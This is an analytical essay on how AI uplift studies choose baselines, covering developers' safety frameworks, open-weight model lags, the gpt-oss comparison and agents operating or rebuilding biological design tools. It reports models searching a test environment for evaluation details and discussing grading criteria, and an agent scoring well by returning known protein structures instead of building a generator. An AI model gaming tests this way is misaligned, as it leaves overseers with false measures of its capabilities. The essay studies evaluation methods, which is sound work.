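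A release rule based on this baseline can also justify opposite outcomes, depending on what the firms believe about each other. Suppose both firms promise to release a model only if it adds no more than 5 points to what people could do otherwise. If each expects the other to hold back, each finds that its own model would add 30 points, and both hold back. If each expects the other to release, each finds that its model would add 2 points, and both release. Both firms keep their promise either way, but 10% of people can do the task if they hold back and 42% can if they release.

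A release rule based on the no-AI baseline would stop both models, whatever the firms expected. But it would be too strict if one of the models were open-weight and already public, because it would still forbid the other firm's release and give up that model's benefits to prevent a rise of 2 points. The right rule for a single firm therefore depends on whether anyone can still stop the other firm's model. If someone can, the useful comparison is between releasing both models and releasing neither, and only a regulator, or the firms by agreement, can act on it.

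### From search engines to rival models

The argument for marginal comparisons began with a no-AI baseline. In 2023, as researchers debated whether governments should restrict powerful open-weight models, the essay *Propaganda or Science* examined the biological evidence that a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI had cited in favour of restrictions. The essay proposed a "principle of substitution", under which supporters of a ban should have evidence that models provide information people cannot easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. A second test, the "blocker principle", was whether a lack of information is a significant obstacle to making a biological weapon. If the obstacle is instead materials or laboratory work, a better source of information would change little.

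The essay used the substitution principle to question Anthropic's claim that models without safeguards could speed up a malicious user compared with internet access alone. Anthropic's experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. The essay asked whether they had spent as long looking for it on the web, and whether the advantage would remain if the user also had textbooks or a journal subscription. It raised a related doubt about a test in which GPT-4 ordered a chemical with the help of several specialised tools. The essay argued that the test should establish how much GPT-4 helped a person who was already able to assemble such a system, which would require comparing the same tools with and without the model.

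The principle of substitution did not address other AI models. Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues brought them into the debate. In a policy brief, they urged people to consider the marginal risk of open models relative to "(a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies", as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a six-step procedure. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the risk that would exist without open models, and identifies the defences that would exist without them. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that releasing the parameters adds, judges how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

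When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models over existing technology. They did not conclude that open models add no risk, though they judged the marginal risk to be low in some cases. They also traced some disagreements about misuse to researchers who had studied different steps under different assumptions.

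Their procedure removes open models from the counterfactual to measure what they add to closed models and older technology. The current-toolkit baseline keeps the open models and removes one closed model. Both comparisons are legitimate, but together they can let every company claim that its model adds little, because a company with a closed model can point to the open models people already have, and a company with an open model can point to the closed ones. The same problem arises in the two-firm case, but here it involves whole classes of models instead of single products.

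Later objections have focused on the changes that a shifting comparison hides. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called it a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point rises gradually and large changes in absolute capability go unnoticed. That objection concerns successive releases, but the two-firm case shows that marginal figures can hide a large change even within a single week.

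### What companies and governments have written

The choice of baseline now has practical consequences mainly in developers' safety frameworks. The most detailed example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July. It contains a version of each of the four baselines.

For known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, the threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, with no comparison specified. For novel weapons, the threshold is whether a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means. This baseline is fixed and includes other companies' models from 2023 or earlier. For automated AI research, the baseline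 is the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI. Anthropic also promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards.

Anthropic accounts for rivals' present-day systems through what it calls marginal risk analysis, which it defines as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

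The policy attaches conditions to such arguments. If Anthropic judges that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

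In the two-firm case, a report that followed these rules would have to disclose the 32 points as well as the 2, or at least admit that the overall risk was high. This is better than reporting only the marginal figure. The weak point is the word "unavoidably". The risk from a downloaded model is unavoidable in a way that the risk from a competitor's hosted service is not, and if two firms each describe the other's model as unavoidable, neither firm's report will account for the remaining 28 points.

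GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the version that introduced this approach, welcomes the added transparency and argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, the policy would have changed the behaviour of competitors whose risks it treats as given.

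OpenAI's pledge to track "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices implies a comparison too. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, a news report on the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision concerns how much protection OpenAI requires, not which tools an uplift study's control group may use. A model could show a large uplift over the internet and still ship with weaker safeguards because of a rival's release. The provision may not last, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting the framework after a new model came close to its critical threshold for cyber capability.

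Of the policies that Gupta and colleagues compared, Meta's is the most explicit about other models, since its baseline includes existing AI. Amazon's definition covers them without naming them. Gupta and colleagues also found that the thresholds of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon largely share three requirements for an uplift study: the users are not experts, the model's help is reliable enough to carry a plan through, and the model gives expert-level instruction that produces material uplift. A study could meet all three whether or not its control group could use other models.

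Gupta and colleagues cite guidance on dual-use models from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the principle that evaluations should mimic the conditions in which people are expected to use a model. In an uplift study, that principle favours giving both groups access to other models wherever real users would have it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has led developers to document how they accept risks as well as how they measure them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices align with the Code and with Californian law. The framework treats analysing a systemic risk and deciding whether to accept it as two steps. An evaluator may give the control group other developers' models during the analysis, or a manager may cite those models when deciding that a measured risk is acceptable.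 If both happen, the same rival model is counted twice in lowering the apparent risk.

### The same tools with and without the model

One proposal for measuring what a release adds is to give every participant all the tools a real user would have, including search, forums, specialised software and open-weight models, and to give half of them the tested model as well. The groups then differ only in access to that model, and neither works under artificial restrictions. The control condition is also easier to enforce, because control participants are allowed to use ordinary chatbots and cannot access the tested model if it is unreleased.

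Researchers still have to decide what counts as realistic, including which open-weight models to allow, whether to remove those models' safeguards, and how much help to give with installing them. Two reasonable teams could make different choices and report different uplifts for the same model. Several researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues would like the field to agree on standard toolkits for common settings, such as academic research, and to state which earlier technology the tested model displaces.

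The biggest drawback is the number of participants needed. In the two-firm case, a trial that compares 10% with 40% needs about 32 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial that compares 40% with 42% needs about 9,500 per group, or 19,000 in total, which is nearly four times as many as took part in the largest study that Paskov and colleagues discussed. A trial of ordinary size would probably find no significant difference. That would show only that the model adds little to a toolkit with which 40% of people already succeed, but a careless reader might take it as evidence that the model is harmless.

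Developers would also have to repeat the work after every major open-weight release, because each one changes the toolkit. Human studies are harder to rerun than benchmarks. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a study did not test some other model, although testing it would mean recruiting a new group of people. The Frontier Model Forum calls uplift studies extremely resource-intensive and doubts that they are feasible, or even informative, for every model. It suggests using them periodically to assess the risk from AI as a whole, then applying the results to representative models.

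A periodic study of that kind would suit the no-AI or frozen baseline, where the effects are large enough for a modest sample to detect, but it would not determine how much any single release adds. For a release decision important enough to justify the expense, researchers could add a third group with only the internet to the two groups that share a full toolkit. In the two-firm case, either firm would then have to publish success rates of 10%, 40% and 42%. Readers could work out from these figures how much AI as a whole has added, how much this release adds, and what share of people can now do the task. The internet-only group would need only a few dozen people, a small addition to a trial that already needs thousands.

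## Updating the baseline as open-weight models improve

An uplift figure goes out of date as the free alternatives to the tested model improve. Suppose 45% of novices complete a task with the tested model and 30% with the best open-weight model available, an uplift of 15 percentage points. Six months later, 45% succeed with a newly released open-weight model. The tested model's uplift over the new model is zero, although it helps people as much as before. The danger has grown, because people can now get the same help from a model that nobody can withdraw.

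Developers release new models faster than researchers complete and publish trials. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, took place in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in 2026. Anyone who uses such a result needs to know how much the alternatives to the tested model have improved since the trial.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The research institute Epoch AI published the broadest estimate in May 2026. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

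This test favors open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations Epoch AI makes by resampling the benchmark scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. The average gap was 8 index points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

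Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Closed developers do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fit the second reason. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on a public software benchmark and by 36 on a private one. The two benchmarks use different kinds of task, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from six months earlier.

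In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer tests of that kind. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

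The lag may not keep shrinking. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October a newer version, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index. This does not show that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests.

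The lag also depends on what equipment people have. The models in these comparisons need powerful servers. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the frontier within a year. The baseline for someone using a home graphics card may therefore trail that for someone who can rent servers. Renting is cheap, though. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

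None of these lags can safely be assumed to hold for biology. AISI says its results can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. The two CAISI tests closest to measuring biological ability also cover physics and chemistry. On one, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, so close to the maximum that the test could hardly reveal a large gap. On the other, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview scored 83%.

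### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it put more emphasis than before on what the release would add to existing technology, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) directly compared gpt-oss on biology with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

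The researchers tested gpt-oss as released and in a version that they had modified to bring out its most dangerous abilities. The modified version had these results:

| Test | What it covers | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | About equal to Kimi K2 | 1 point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Lower |
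| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed | Significantly higher than all three | Lower |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Pathogens, virology and other biology | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, on average | Similar on average |

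Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance the frontier. On cybersecurity tests, no version of gpt-oss beat o3. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. The researchers did not modify the rival models or give them the same tools, so they acknowledge that they underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. On most of the tests, an open-weight rival performed at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss without web browsing. The comparison could also understate the lead, because the researchers did not try combining gpt-oss with other models, which they list among the methods that could raise performance.

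Part of the baseline was out of date before the study appeared. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio's tests had finished, so those tests include only DeepSeek R1 from the open-weight group. By April 2026, a later version of Kimi had scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, against 140.8 for gpt-oss. A developer releasing a model with gpt-oss's abilities then would have had a much stronger baseline.

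The study compared models without having participants use them, so it did not measure uplift. A lead of 3 to 5 points on a test does not necessarily mean that 3 to 5% more people would complete a task. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores may miss differences in ease of use and in how often the models invent answers. A novice might get more from the lower-scoring model if it is easier to run or makes fewer mistakes that a novice cannot spot.

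### Subtracting one trial's result from another's

A developer can estimate the difference between two models without running a new trial if people have already used each model in a separate trial. Suppose model A raised success by 35 percentage points over the internet alone in one trial, and open-weight model B raised it by 30 points in another. A's estimated advantage over B is then 5 points. Medical statisticians call this an indirect comparison and use it when nobody has tested two drugs against each other.

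Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 6 points, roughly what a trial with 90 people per group would give. When two independent estimates are subtracted, their errors combine:

√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 points, in each direction, so Model A could be anywhere from 12 points worse than Model B to 22 points better. Each trial found a clear benefit over the internet, but together they cannot show which model helps more. Narrowing the interval to 5 points in each direction would take about 11 times as many people in each trial.

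That interval accounts only for chance variation. The subtraction also assumes that B would have added the same 30 points in A's trial, which requires the tasks, participants and control conditions to match. Suppose success rose from 10% to 45% with A and from 15% to 45% with B, and the control group did better in B's trial because search engines had begun to show AI answers by then. The same share of participants succeeded with each model, so the 5-point difference in uplift comes entirely from the control groups. Adding participants would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct this error.

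Published results show that a newer model's measured advantage over an older one can depend on which trial supplies the older model's figure. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a trial in which people drafted plans to acquire a biological weapon. In the later Claude 4 trial, on the same kind of task, the ratio was only 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 2.5 for Opus 4, so people with Opus 4 scored about 1.7 times as high as people with the older model. Using the older model's figure from the earlier report would make that only 1.2 times as high. The Claude 4 trial had groups of eight to ten people, so chance alone could explain the discrepancy.

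The current-toolkit baseline requires an estimate of what people would gain by having A *as well as* B. Even a precise subtraction estimates only what they would gain by using A *instead of* B. The two gains can differ because models may complement each other or give conflicting advice.

### Reference arms, bridging trials and forecasts

Researchers can make separate trials easier to compare by repeating a reference arm, a group that has the same tools in every trial, and measuring each new model against it. A stored open-weight model suits this purpose, but a hosted model works only if its developer keeps the old version available. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want developers to guarantee that availability for the length of a study and to give researchers secure access to older versions. The Claude 4 trial's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show the value of retesting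 an older model alongside new ones.

A reference arm also helps when participants change. One interviewee warned that even the same group of people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with LLMs. If that familiarity helps them equally with the reference model and the new one, the difference between the groups stays the same. But a reference arm reduces bias, not random error, so with the same group sizes as before, an indirect comparison through it still has a margin of error of about 17 points. It is also poor at detecting changes between trials. With 90 people in the reference arm each time, a rise in its success rate from 40% to 50% could easily be chance.

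A small bridging trial avoids the mismatch. Researchers recruit new participants, give them the same tasks in the same weeks, and randomly assign them to A or B. With 50 people per group and success rates of about 45% and 40%, the margin of error is about 19 points. This is slightly wider than the margin for the indirect comparison, but the result doesn't depend on the two old trials being comparable. If the direct and indirect estimates agree, researchers can combine them to reduce the margin to about 13 points, though the combined estimate again depends partly on the old trials being comparable.

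A bridging trial of this size can detect a difference of 30 points but not one of 5, which would need about 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detection. It can therefore show whether a tested model still has a large lead over the free alternatives. Researchers can also give one group a free model and the other group both that model and the tested one, to measure what the tested model adds.

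The cheapest option is to predict uplift from benchmark scores, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose. They suggest a regression, a formula fitted to past studies:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ.

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight that best fits the results of earlier human trials. Developers could then run a new model on the benchmarks and forecast its uplift without recruiting participants. Vaccaro and colleagues propose keeping human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast crosses a set threshold. They also propose using different benchmarks for different risks, such as biology exams for biological risk and coding tests for cyber risk.

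They have not fitted the formula to data, and little data is available. Their list of studies contains nine uplift ratios, from five studies and several tasks. A formula with many benchmarks could match those nine results almost perfectly and still predict new ones poorly.

A formula fitted to closed models will also predict too much uplift for open-weight models if their public benchmark scores overstate their capabilities, as Epoch suspects. The baseline will then be too high, so the tested model will seem to add less than it does and its release will look safer than it is. Amazon's study is another reason to be cautious about such forecasts, since its model's chemical content was rated highly but produced no material uplift.

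Benchmark scores are more useful for deciding when to run a bridging trial than for replacing one. If the best open-weight model still scores far below the tested model on every relevant test, including private ones, the old baseline is probably usable for a while. Once an open-weight model scores close to the tested model, researchers need to check the baseline with human participants.

### How small gains accumulate

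Keeping the baseline current can create a "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases add up unnoticed. Suppose developers may release a model only if it adds no more than 5 percentage points to what people can already do. If five models come out in turn, each adding 4 points and then joining the baseline for the next, all five meet the limit even though together they add 20 points.

| Release | People who succeed | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the original toolkit |
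|---|---|---|---|
| Original toolkit | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |

Every release stays within the limit, yet by the end three times as many people can do the task. If five different companies made the five models, no company has added more than 4 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this concern about open-weight models in particular. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level.

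General capability shows a similar pattern. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models was about 7 points before late 2025 and about 8 points in early 2026. Meanwhile, the best closed score rose from 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 159 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026). A company that reported only its lead over open-weight models could have published nearly the same number throughout, even though both kinds of model improved substantially. The index measures test performance rather than uplift, but an uplift figure could hide progress in the same way if its baseline rose with open-weight models.

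The usual reply is that developers should report a fixed baseline alongside the moving one. In the example, the second release would show a gain of 4 points over its predecessor and 8 over the original toolkit, so readers can see that the total gain has passed 5 points. The moving baseline is still useful for judging what that release adds.

This would take longer to work in a trial than on paper because the measurements have error. With a standard error of 6 points, a measured gain of 8 points is compatible with no gain, and only the fifth release's gain of 20 points would be clearly above 5 points. Researchers could reduce the error by pooling repeated trials that use the same tasks and a stable reference arm.

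A fixed baseline also needs its own limit. If the 5-point limit applied to the total, it would block the second release and every later one, even a model that added only 2 points to what people could already do with the first. A higher limit on the total would allow such models, and crossing it could prompt a review of the whole group of models instead of an automatic ban on the latest. The review could then consider which earlier gains are still reversible.

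## Whether testers should have biological design tools and scientific software

An attacker could use biological design tools as well as chatbots and search engines. Biologists use these specialised programs to predict and design proteins, genetic sequences and other molecules. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) noted that most risk assessments of AI in biology had focused on general chatbots, and that little empirical research existed on the risks of specialised tools. Anyone planning an uplift study therefore has few precedents for deciding whether testers should have these tools.

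### How a design tool differs from a chatbot

ProteinMPNN, a widely used design tool, takes the three-dimensional coordinates of a protein's backbone and returns a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. Another design tool, RFdiffusion3, generates new protein shapes. The RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019.

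Biological design tools usually require knowledge of both biology and computing, whereas anyone who can write a question can start using a chatbot. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), users often have to choose the right tool, work from a command line, prepare the inputs, write their own scripts and combine several tools. Lee and colleagues add that many tools have no accessible interface to guide a newcomer.

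The outputs also need interpretation. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran ProteinMPNN on proteins with known sequences, and its designs matched the natural sequence at 51% of positions. Many different sequences can fold into the same shape, so a good design need not match the natural one, and designs this accurate fold correctly in 76% to 88% of laboratory tests. A newcomer who didn't know this might take the 51% match for failure.

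### Explaining, operating and building

A language model can explain such software to a person, who then installs and runs it. As an agent, the model can run the software itself. It can also build a replacement for a tool that the person can't get. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, add modifying an existing tool, which falls between operating a tool and building one.

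Lee and colleagues tested the first two kinds of help on four closed and three open-weight models from early 2026. They began with 61 questions about which tool suits a given purpose, each asked in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On multiple-choice questions that only described a function, six of the seven models scored above 80%. All seven did worse on questions that described a biological goal with some risk. Some of that drop came from refusals, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the second may have been harder.

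The questions about biological goals measure only how well a model chooses a tool. Lee and colleagues say these questions measure the marginal uplift a model may provide in that choice, but nobody tested how often people would find a suitable tool with a search engine. If most people would, the uplift from a model that scores 80% could be close to zero.

The researchers then asked the agents to operate two tools, one that scores mutations in viral proteins and one that designs new proteins, with ten attempts at each version of a task. The agents could operate both tools, but most could not do so every time. On the mutation task, the models that agreed to try had high success rates, and many failures came from a single mistake. The researchers think a person checking the agent's work might have caught many of these mistakes, but they did not test this. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused the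 mutation task or were blocked by content filters so often that their ability to do it remains unknown.

The researchers scored whether the agents followed a sensible procedure, not whether the resulting protein would work. They chose this measure to separate the agent's skill from the quality of the design tool. An uplift study that scored only the final protein would measure both together, since someone who barely understands a good tool can still get a good design from it.

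### Tests by developers and independent researchers

Developers have also tested whether their models can operate design tools. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for its 2024 model o1, which reports that a specially trained version of GPT-4o succeeded in 10% of attempts at a task with AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The other models tested, including o1, scored 0%. Lee and colleagues criticize such reports for often leaving out the method and covering few models. Righetti and colleagues write that by April 2026 most leading companies tested whether their models gave hazardous biological information or helped people operate design tools, and cite Claude Mythos as an example. They found no sign that companies systematically tested whether models could modify tools or build new ones.

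The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by a developer, shows how unreliable these tests can be. It includes a DNA design task from a SecureBio benchmark. The task has only ten items, so one more success raises a score by ten percentage points. Several models also discussed the likely grading criteria while they worked, and some searched the test environment for information about the evaluation.

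SecureBio's benchmark does include human scores. An early summary, *ABC-Bench*, reports that biologists with doctorates and coding experience averaged 24% on its tasks, against 53% for the best model at the time, Grok 3. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the models' advantage is clearest on well-documented technical procedures, and that results are mixed on tasks that call for biological creativity. These studies compare people with agents, so they don't show how much people gain from using an agent. The gain could be small if people can't tell when the agent is wrong.

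RAND's researchers took a harmless design task as far as the laboratory. In RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), eight models designed DNA and worked with a simulated DNA synthesiser. The targets were a harmless protein that glows green and a gene from an influenza virus. All eight models produced biologically coherent DNA segments in some attempts. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary by a University of Virginia researcher, reports that models older than GPT-5 kept missing one requirement of the task, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every criterion, including expert review.

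The researchers took one design for the glowing protein from an agent running on OpenAI's o3 and had the DNA made. Bacteria carrying the DNA glowed green, which showed that an agent's design can work in a living cell, but one success is little evidence of how often this would happen. Four of the models refused every request about influenza. Claude Opus 4 and o3 refused about half the time even when the request was about the harmless protein, so a harmless task does not guarantee that a model will cooperate.

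None of these tests shows how much of the result came from the software alone. *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026) offers a way to measure this. It compares agents on 76 protein design tasks with human experts and with a fixed pipeline, a program that runs design tools in a set order without a language model. If an agent scores no higher than the pipeline, its judgment has added nothing. On the leaderboard of Romero Lab's *BioDesignBench*, the best agents beat the pipeline. DeepSeek V3 scored 60.4 and GPT-5 55.6, against 61.2 for a human expert. The agents checked their designs with software only 14% as intensively as experts did, so a person who knew to ask for more checks might get better results from the same agent.

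### Rebuilding a tool from its description

*ReproBAIT*, by researchers at AISI and SecureBio, tests whether coding agents can build replacements for biological tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues chose ProteinMPNN, RFdiffusion3 and a closed-source tool for designing drug-like molecules, which they leave unnamed for commercial reasons. In each attempt, the agent received either the abstract of the paper describing the tool or the full paper, along with training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access. The agents made three attempts for each combination of agent, tool and description, 72 in all.

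The researchers scored a rebuilt tool by its fidelity:

fidelity = rebuilt tool's score ÷ original tool's score × 100%.

They used one main measure for each tool. For ProteinMPNN, it was how closely the designed sequences matched natural ones. For the molecular tool, it was the share of chemically valid outputs, and for RFdiffusion3, it was the share of generated shapes that a protein could plausibly fold into. The table gives the average fidelity with the abstract alone, then with the full paper.

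| Agent | ProteinMPNN | Closed-source molecular tool | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0%, 109.5% | 101.6%, 100.7% | 19.6%, 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1%, 90.5% | 100.8%, 99.5% | 101.1%, 99.6% (copied known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1%, 92.0% | 100.7%, 99.2% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9%, 76.7% | 100.5%, 99.9% | 2.1%, 18.2% |

On ProteinMPNN, access to the full paper raised average fidelity from 84.5% to 92.2%. Claude Opus 5's rebuilt version beat the original on the chosen measure, but Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute this to heavier optimisation for that measure and do not claim it is better overall. The original training code, run for the same 12 hours, reached 89%.

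The impressive results for the molecular tool are weaker evidence of the agents' ability. The original tool's outputs were valid 97.5% of the time, so no rebuilt tool could exceed a fidelity of 102.6%, and the measure could hardly separate a good agent from an excellent one. Valid molecules may also be useless as drugs. The agents rebuilt only the part of the tool that generates molecules.

No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. An uplift study that relied on the main score alone would have counted this as a success. The two best attempts by Claude Opus 5 reached about 60%, but nearly all their shapes lacked a common structural feature found in 98 of the original's 100 shapes. The original code scored zero under the same limits, so 12 hours may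 be too short for anyone.

Some agents may have remembered published code instead of working from the description. An automated judge found signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts to reproduce ProteinMPNN, 4 of 24 for RFdiffusion3 and 3 of 24 for the closed-source molecular tool. The closed-source tool matters most for safety, because anyone can download the other two. It showed the fewest signs of recall, but it was also the simplest and had the least informative measure.

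An attempt cost $21 on average, including the agent and the graphics processor but not the training data, which the researchers supplied. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 now, while the database it learned from had cost about $12 billion to create. A coding agent would help an attacker much less if the necessary data did not exist or the attacker could not get it.

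### When the tested model builds the tool

*ReproBAIT* had no human participants, so it did not measure uplift, but it does raise a problem for uplift studies. If a tester uses the tested model to build a design tool and then succeeds with that tool, researchers could attribute the success to either the model or the outside toolkit.

In a hypothetical example, 10% of testers complete a task without a closed-source tool and 40% complete it with the tool. The tested model can build a working replacement for half of the testers and helps in no other way. If neither group has the original tool, the success rate is 10% in the control group and 25% in the group with the model (half at 40% and half at 10%), an uplift of 15 percentage points. If both groups have the original tool, both succeed 40% of the time and the uplift is zero.

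The first trial is right for an attacker who can't get the original tool, and the second for one who already has it. In the first, the rebuilt tool is part of the model's effect because no tester would have had it otherwise, so researchers should not exclude testers who built one. If they did, the remaining testers in the example's model group would succeed only 10% of the time, and the uplift would wrongly appear to be zero.

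The answer changes again if both arms have an open-weight coding agent. If that agent can build the replacement as often as the tested model can, the control group also succeeds 25% of the time, and the tested model adds nothing. This is a realistic possibility for simple tools, since in *ReproBAIT* the open-weight Kimi K3 did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on ProteinMPNN and on the molecular tool. A control group with the current toolkit should therefore have the design tools that are already public, and also an open-weight coding agent wherever real users would have one.

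A rebuilt tool can also remain available after the model that built it is withdrawn. If one person posts the tool online, people who have never used the model can download it. A trial that compares individual testers doesn't measure this effect on other people, and it could underestimate the uplift if someone in the group with the model shared a tool with the control group.

### Matching the tools to the attacker

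The main reasons to give testers design tools are that capable attackers would have them and that a model's main contribution may be to make them usable. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model can lower barriers without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise that existing tools require. It wants evaluators to test models and biological tools together. A study that excludes the tools would miss any such contribution, however many people took part.

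One argument for leaving out biological design tools and scientific software is that novices may never get far enough to need them. The others are that including them makes the study more hazardous, makes it harder to tell what caused the results, and raises staff and computing costs. How much these arguments matter depends on which attacker the study is meant to represent.

The first objection is strong for a novice working in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, only 5.2% of the LLM arm and 6.6% of the Internet arm completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks. Better design software would probably have done little for people struggling with basic laboratory work. The objection is weaker for tasks done entirely on a computer, because an agent can find and run a tool the novice has never heard of.

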